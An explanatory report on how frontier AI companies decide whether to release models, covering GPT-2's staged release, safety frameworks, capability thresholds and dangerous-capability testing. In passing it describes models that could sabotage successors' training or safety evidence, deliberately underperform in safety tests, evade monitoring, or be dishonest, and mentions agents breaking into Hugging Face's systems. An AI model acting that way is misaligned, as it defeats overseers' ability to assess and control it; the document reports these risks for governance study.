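# How frontier AI companies decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the chief science officer's part in the decision

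## What a release decision is and how the practice began

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, they test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as assisting with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. People at the company then judge whether the protections around the model are good enough, and someone with the authority approves the release, narrows it or refuses it. The companies began writing this procedure themselves in 2023, when no law prescribed one, and have revised it often.

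The senior scientists who take part include Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The two have different powers over a release.

### What a company decides

A company faces at least four decisions over the life of a model: whether to train it or continue training it, whether to use it in-house, whether to give selected outsiders access, and whether to offer it to everyone. Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems, before or without any release. A limited release gives access to selected organisations or users, and a general release gives access to the public or to any paying customer.

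The risks change from one step to the next. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, the weights, and whoever copies the file has the model, so theft is a danger before any customer uses it. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), therefore separated the risks of merely possessing a model, including its theft or its escape during internal use, from the risks of people actively using it, including misuse by the company's own staff. Three years later, internal deployment has its own checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, covers unreleased models and has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) distinguishes continued development, internal use and outside deployment as things the company may approve. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*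 (2026), a Japanese press report, OpenAI published separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment on 18 November 2026. Training is to run without an internet connection, and OpenAI has a mechanism to halt a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

At every step the company also chooses safeguards that reduce the chance of harm, such as refusals, misuse filters, access limits and protection against theft. The decision is therefore usually about who can use the model and under what safeguards, not only whether to release it. For example, if a model can find and exploit flaws in software, the company can keep it in-house under monitoring. It can also give early access to the firms that maintain browsers and operating systems so that they can fix the flaws first, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April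 2026. Or it can sell access to everyone but block hacking requests, except from security researchers it has vetted.

The written rules allowed limited releases from the beginning. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed "tiered access", under which, for example, a small group of vetted cancer researchers might use risky biology capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) treated restricting a model to trusted parties as a possible way to reduce its risk to the permitted level. A model that is too dangerous for general release may therefore be acceptable for a limited one, which makes outright refusal rare.

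Publishing a model's weights is close to irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its servers, or improve the filters around it, but it cannot recall published weights. Anthropic conceded in its 2023 policy that a model with seriously dangerous abilities might never pass the required red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to get harmful results out of a model) if the company released the weights, because outsiders could train the safeguards away. Under the same policy, if Anthropic learned that it had underestimated a model already on sale through its own servers, it would stop supplying new customers and reassess existing ones.

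### The usual sequence

Companies differ in the details, but the process generally runs as follows.

1. The company sets a capability threshold: a level of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which it says stronger protections are necessary. The published policy that links thresholds to protections and to decision procedures is its safety framework. Anthropic's is the RSP and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.
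2. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do. Often they are after uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with other resources. A low score is only as good as the elicitation behind it, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do.
3. The company puts safeguards in place and tests those as well.
4. Staff write down why the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, is acceptable. A structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence and tied to a stated use, is a safety case. Some arguments lean instead on marginal risk: what a release adds to the risk that already exists, including the risk from other companies' models.
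5. Named people sign. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive charged with carrying out the RSP, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that can appoint a majority of the board. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of staff who review the evidence and advise the leadership. It also has a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which can delay a major release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025.
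6. The company publishes a system card, the document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also issues a periodic Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it is going ahead.

Real cases are less orderly. Both companies planned from the start to test models during training as well as after it, and if a safeguard is weak, staff may have to do more work before anyone signs off on the release.

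### GPT-2, withheld and then released

None of this existed when OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page of plausible prose on many subjects, and on familiar ones it succeeded about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses that worried OpenAI: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset, and released a much smaller version with a technical paper.

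The seven signatories called the decision an experiment and admitted they were not sure it was right. They knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but they hoped to limit the number of organisations that did so at first and to give the field time to talk. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, and two other signatories, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic.

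The phrase "too dangerous to release", which became associated with the episode, does not appear in the announcement. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, attributed it to the press coverage. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, argued against release. It rejected comparisons with Photoshop because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding the model was correct, but criticized how the decision was handled, particularly the habit of hinting at dangers without supporting evidence.

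In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of the model, with time to study the effects of each. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's stance, which fits the February announcement, in which OpenAI promised only further discussion in six months. By November, however, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, while selected research partners studied the larger models ahead of the public. It published the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

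In the meantime, OpenAI had learned quite a lot about whether its fears were plausible. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had picked out some of the samples. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but the one it released in November was only about 95% accurate. However, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while conceding that it could not see every threat.

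That record of little misuse over nine months doesn't show who was right in February, because one would expect it whether the danger had been exaggerated or the caution had worked. It is clearer that the delay could not have lasted, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version several times larger. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI in adopting staged release.

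OpenAI gave reasons for each step that are similar to those given in later release decisions. In May it argued that many others could already build something as good as the version it was releasing. In November it said that readers had rated the full model's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. Both arguments are about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. But if each release is compared only with the last one, a series of small enough increases will always pass. The version released in May had scored 6.07, and nobody had said beforehand what score would be too high.

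### Written rules, 2023

The remedy was to decide in advance what would count as too dangerous. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, which took effect on 19 September 2023. Its core was a rule that if a model reaches a certain capability, a stricter set of safeguards must be in place, which Anthropic (2026) later called an if-then commitment.

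The policy dealt only with catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model and impossible without it. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was rated ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle.

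Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) to avoid overshooting a threshold during training. It also planned to design the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold margin. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because it had no technique for predicting one with confidence. The delay was minor, but Anthropic's promise never to train past a threshold by accident depended on the margin.

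A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy is relevant to the GPT-2 reasoning. Anthropic would measure risk against a baseline that could shift, for instance as defences improved, but it excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. Otherwise, each company could use the others' recklessness as an excuse, leading to a "race to the bottom".

OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Staff would grade each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both with and without safeguards. With safeguards, a model had to score medium or below to be deployed and high or below to be developed further. Anthropic listed required protections for each level of ability, whereas OpenAI based permission on the risk that remained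 after safeguards, which gave graders more to decide. The chief executive or a delegate made the final decision and could do so without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, but the board could reverse it.

### The Seoul commitments and after

Governments became involved at the AI summit in Seoul, where Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 that 16 organisations had agreed to a common set of promises. These included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

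*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, committed each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to name thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how the company had chosen them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had stayed below them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, so the commitments mainly put new pressure on companies without one. The UK government announced that 27 countries had also agreed to work on shared thresholds of their own. In February 2026, Anthropic still described government action on AI safety as slow.

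Some of the voluntary practice has since become law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, names California, New York and the European Union as places whose rules build on such frameworks. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, its fifth version that year (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and its next model had come close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

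## The thresholds that define "too dangerous"

A safety framework can be no stricter than its thresholds. Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of the RSP, in effect since 8 July 2026. OpenAI applies those in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025.

### How a company builds a threshold

A threshold starts from a threat model, which is an account of how a particular harm could come about. A threat model usually specifies an actor, a task, a degree of help and a scale of harm. In OpenAI's lower biological threshold, called High, the actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the task is to create a known biological or chemical threat. To reach the threshold, a model must give the novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help the novice would not otherwise have had. The scale comes from OpenAI's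 definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The same danger falls under OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, if the actor is an expert and the threat is new and highly dangerous. In general, High means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical means it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

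OpenAI measures the novice's gain against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A fixed date avoids the problem OpenAI had with GPT-2, because small steps add up when they are all measured from the same baseline. Anthropic also uses a fixed date in its threshold for novel weapons, comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, the harm must be severe, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning the same actor could not cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three dangers currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Because of the measurement condition, a danger that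 nobody yet knows how to measure gets no threshold, however serious it is.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage differs in that the model itself is the actor. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. Such a system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A company can therefore push an unchanged model over the threshold by giving it more access. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

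### The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

| Danger | Who is helped to do what | Consequence of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds get significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Anthropic keeps up its "ASL-3" protections: misuse filters, vetted access for trusted users, security against theft |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team can do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | Anthropic extends protections of at least that strength to more uses and advises policymakers on detection and response |
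| Anthropic: sabotage by the model | The model could plausibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe | Anthropic reports on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports |
| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Anthropic pursues ambitious security projects, logs all critical development work, tests alignment systematically and submits its reports on this to outside review |
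| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | A novice gets meaningful help to create a known threat | OpenAI needs strong security, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, can complete the whole production cycle unaided | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
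| OpenAI: cyber, High | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
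| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | Every OpenAI researcher in effect gains a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI needs strong security |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model fully automates AI research | OpenAI halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

The two companies differ most in the right-hand column. OpenAI's Critical thresholds require it to stop, at least until it has written down what safeguards would be enough. It first applied one of them on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated the model Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Anthropic's planned measures do not include a halt, because in February 2026 it gave up its general pledge to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

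Anthropic also publishes a second, more demanding list of what every frontier developer should do at each threshold. For novel weapons and automated research, for example, it recommends security at roughly the second-highest of the five levels defined by the think tank RAND. But Anthropic will not promise to follow that list if other developers do not.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches one of these levels if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) revised the definitions that month to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and it applies some protections before a model reaches a level. On 17 April 2026, it added Tracked Capability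 Levels in certain domains.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which partly inspired OpenAI's five conditions, set two thresholds. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and would not release a model that would only make one significantly easier. The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 set a limit on its models' behaviour instead of their ability. They should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. This limit is easy to check, but it measures only how well the refusals work, not how dangerous the model would be without them.

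### A biological threshold, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Deciding whether a model meets this threshold requires judgement about almost every phrase in it.

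Anthropic doesn't quantify "significantly help." Suppose that students who use the model make half as many serious mistakes in planning an attack as students who use a search engine. Even that large a reduction may add very little danger if one remaining mistake is enough to ruin the attempt. Anthropic also gives no baseline year here, though it does for novel weapons, so someone has to decide what to compare the help with.

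Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A software engineer and a microbiologist both have one, but only the microbiologist is likely to have grown bacteria, so a study's result could depend on whom it recruits. The threshold also covers groups, which makes it even harder to apply. Ten people can divide the work and pool what they know, so a model that is no use to a lone attacker might be enough for them.

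Read literally, "create/obtain and deploy" requires a model to help with every step, so one that is excellent at helping someone grow a pathogen but poor at helping them spread it would stay below the threshold. But an attacker might already know how to spread it, so someone has to decide how much partial help counts.

Anthropic's definition of catastrophe has become vaguer since 2023, when the company defined it in deaths and dollars of damage. In its current policy, catastrophic risk has its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it's hard to tell whether it would be catastrophic by Anthropic's current one.

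Some of this looseness comes from a change Anthropic made in October 2024, when it stopped tying its thresholds to tests specified in advance. Its most accurate tests kept changing, and a fixed test might miss a new danger or trigger too early. The drawback is that results can be inconclusive. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the available biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. For known weapons, Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by keeping its protections in place.

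The threshold for novel weapons is more concrete, at least since Anthropic rewrote it on 26 May 2026. It applies to a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must be able to "functionally substitute" for expertise that only a small number of people have (Anthropic suggests hundreds). The weapon's consequences must potentially be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

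In March 2025 Anthropic had instead asked whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. The present threshold concerns a smaller actor, which makes it easier to cross, but it also requires the model to substitute for an expert from the design of the agent to its release, which is much harder than helping one. A model that made existing experts twice as fast without being able to replace them might well have crossed the 2025 threshold but would probably not cross the present one.

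### The research threshold

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. The fear is that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems, which will speed up development further, until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. The company added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower threshold concerned a model that could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher one concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress.

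On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, whose test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year".

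That sentence could mean either that AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If computing power is the bottleneck, for example, faster researchers may just spend longer waiting for it. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic chose the first meaning. It described the change on its website as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog.

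Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so effective scale increases 9-fold. Two normal years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that happens in a single year. An 18-fold increase in a year would not be enough.

Version 3.4, on 8 July, dealt with another puzzle. Imagine that progress would have fallen to half its usual speed because the easy improvements had run out, but that AI tools kept it level. AI would then have doubled the speed compared with what would have happened otherwise, yet nothing would be accelerating. Anthropic decided that this does not count, since the threshold is supposed to catch the start of a runaway process. To meet the current test:

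- Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

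The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

Anthropic first applied the new definition almost immediately, in its August Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July and put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked the relevant section with access to the unpublished version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, attributes this to METR's calculation that the private report's figures imply a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still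 leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress to within 2 per cent, so the number makes the threshold look more exact than it is.

On 10 November Anthropic told the US stock market regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that forecasts are useful here because by the time a trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already over. But the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision are not fully public, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic is also considering a further change to the policy to keep humans in control of model development,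 according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger is much higher. A model can reach it by being a research agent of superhuman ability, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. The two companies' measures are not identical, but a company could double its pace, which is enough for Anthropic's threshold, and still be far below OpenAI's.

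### ASL-4 and the charge of moving the line

The obvious objection to all this rewriting is that companies redraw their thresholds just as their models approach them. The best-known example is ASL-4.

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a kind of model and the protections it needed. In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed the term to the protections alone. On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of the policy, it withdrew its 2023 promise to define the next level in advance. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it still had not written the ASL-4 definition that the original policy called for.

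Anthropic did not break the rules in force that May, because it had changed them seven weeks earlier and published the change. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in groups that match numbered levels, so it made more sense to review all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold above the existing ones, for state weapons programmes. But the 2023 promise was meant to make Anthropic write the next rule before it had a product whose release depended on it, and a review at the time of the upgrade comes too late to do that.

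Anthropic has since stopped defining levels for future models, though it still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has. It found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that if the standard is a "strong argument" and the company can change the text at any time, everything depends on trust. Earlier in the review, thezvi credits Anthropic with being open about the change but maintains that it broke promises that others had relied on.

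In October 2024 Anthropic decided that early signs of self-replication did not justify ASL-3 protections after all, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. Anthropic's current policy does not include the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, which the company was finding hard to rule out in February 2026. But Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds.

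The companies reply that they wrote the early definitions before they understood the subject, and that these proved unworkable. Anthropic says the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI is rewriting its framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

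This reply is partly right. The sentence about two years of progress in one was ambiguous, and keeping it would have been silly. Companies also do not always change a threshold in time to avoid meeting it: OpenAI rated Astra Critical while the old wording still applied, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met nine days before its shares began trading. But ambiguity does not justify removing a threshold. When Anthropic could no longer say confidently that its models were below the entry-level threshold, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, which is close to what the threshold would have required. Writing the report was a better response to the uncertainty than deleting the test, though Anthropic did both within a month.

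### Dangers without a threshold

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Evidently a company can hold a model back without a threshold, but then outsiders have no prior rule to judge it by. The current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the one Anthropic added in March 2025 also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

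OpenAI classes nuclear and radiological weapons as a "Research Category", a danger it studies but for which it has set no High or Critical level. Other Research Categories include a model's ability to replicate itself, act alone over long periods, undermine its safeguards, or deliberately underperform in safety tests. These categories can still affect a decision. For example, if a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI is supposed to find a way around the underperformance or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

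OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that much of the answer to persuasive AI lies with society but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, does cover harmful manipulation and loss of control.

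A model can also be unfit for release because of how it behaves, whatever its abilities. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the danger grows with its abilities. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber capability, because such a model might be able to evade the company's monitoring. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay from the time of the 2025 revision, welcomes the attention to internal use but calls the proposed safeguards inadequate.

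Anthropic expects that, as it becomes harder to show that models are incapable of sabotage, developers will need evidence that their models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. A company that found such a tendency would lose that part of its argument that the model is safe, and might have to withhold the model until it had fixed the problem. In 2025, xAI said it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

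## How dangerous capabilities are tested before release

A phrase like "significantly help" is too vague to measure directly, so the company has to turn it into tasks that a model or a person can attempt, find someone to grade the results, and decide what score would matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes how the company did this for one model with two names. Fable 5.1 is the general release, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

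### The steps and their timing

| Step | When | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on snapshots (copies of the model saved during training) | Throughout training | A trend, and early warning of a jump |
| Tests on a version without refusals | During and after training | The ability underneath the safeguards |
| Elicitation | At every test | Scores closer to what a determined user could get |
| Automated tests | On snapshots and on the final version | Scores that staff can compare across models |
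| Probing by experts | Before release, often on an earlier snapshot | An account of where the model helps and where it fails |
| Trials with human participants | Before release, for the most capable models | The difference the model makes to people |
| Outside testers | Before release, sometimes for only two weeks | Evidence from people the company does not employ |
| System card | Release day | The public record |

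Anthropic bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, because rushed testers were worse at drawing out what the models could do.

A normal Claude model refuses most requests for help with weapons, and testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have given a useful answer. Anthropic therefore uses a "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards, for the tests most prone to refusals. But the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that this version's scientific reasoning was somewhat worse than the final model's, which modestly lowered the company's confidence in the results. In May 2025, the finished Claude Opus 4 beat its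 helpful-only version on a long virology task, according to the model's system card, so testing only the helpful-only version would have underestimated the finished model.

To elicit a model's full abilities, staff give it search tools, specialist software and time to reason. They also study its failures and rewrite their instructions to get around them. They may count the best of several attempts, since an attacker who can recognise a good answer can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five tries about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

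Some tests are automated, which makes them easy to repeat. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The company also uses harmless design problems as early indicators of whether a model could help develop novel weapons. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics built one of these problems from unpublished data. It requires a model to predict how well RNA sequences perform and then design better ones. Mythos 5.1 did better on average than three-quarters of the 57 skilled people to whom Dyno had already given the problem, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction half beat the best person.

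Specialists in biological and chemical defence tested Mythos 5.1 by working through attack scenarios with it and rating its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. But the experts agreed on some faults that no multiple-choice test would have revealed: the model offered over-optimistic plans, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and corrected itself only when a user knew enough to challenge it.

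### Showing danger and ruling it out

In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of test. A rule-out test is comparatively easy, so if a model fails it, the company can be confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A rule-in test is much harder, and consistent success would show that the model has the ability. Rule-in tests usually need trials with people, which are slow and complicated.

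Passing a rule-out test removes one reason for thinking a model safe, but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. On the long virology tasks of 2025, a score below 50% ruled the danger out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and anything between called for more investigation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so these tasks didn't rule out the danger for that model either, but Anthropic judged from its other evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

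Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists.

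Companies add safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, because missing safeguards could contribute to mass deaths, while unnecessary ones cost money and block some legitimate research. Waiting for proof would also mean either holding the model back for months or selling it without safeguards in the meantime.

Once the precautionary safeguards are in place, Anthropic does not have to settle whether a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, and it may spend less time on the question.

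Anthropic has been less strict about its higher threshold, for novel weapons. In an exercise for Mythos 5.1, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the group that ran the exercise that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario.

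The five teams' results make it harder for Anthropic to show that its model cannot replace a rare specialist. Anthropic still concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Five teams are too few to overturn that conclusion or to rule much out, and planning a defence for a crop is very different from building a weapon. Because of the uncertainty, Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with biology more tightly than Claude Opus 5's.

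### The weapons-planning trial of Claude Opus 4

Even a model with extensive knowledge can be of little use to a beginner. Anthropic argues that a test of usefulness should involve real people, resemble the actual threat, and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet. In July 2025, Anthropic was the only one of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, to have reported such a trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

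To test Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

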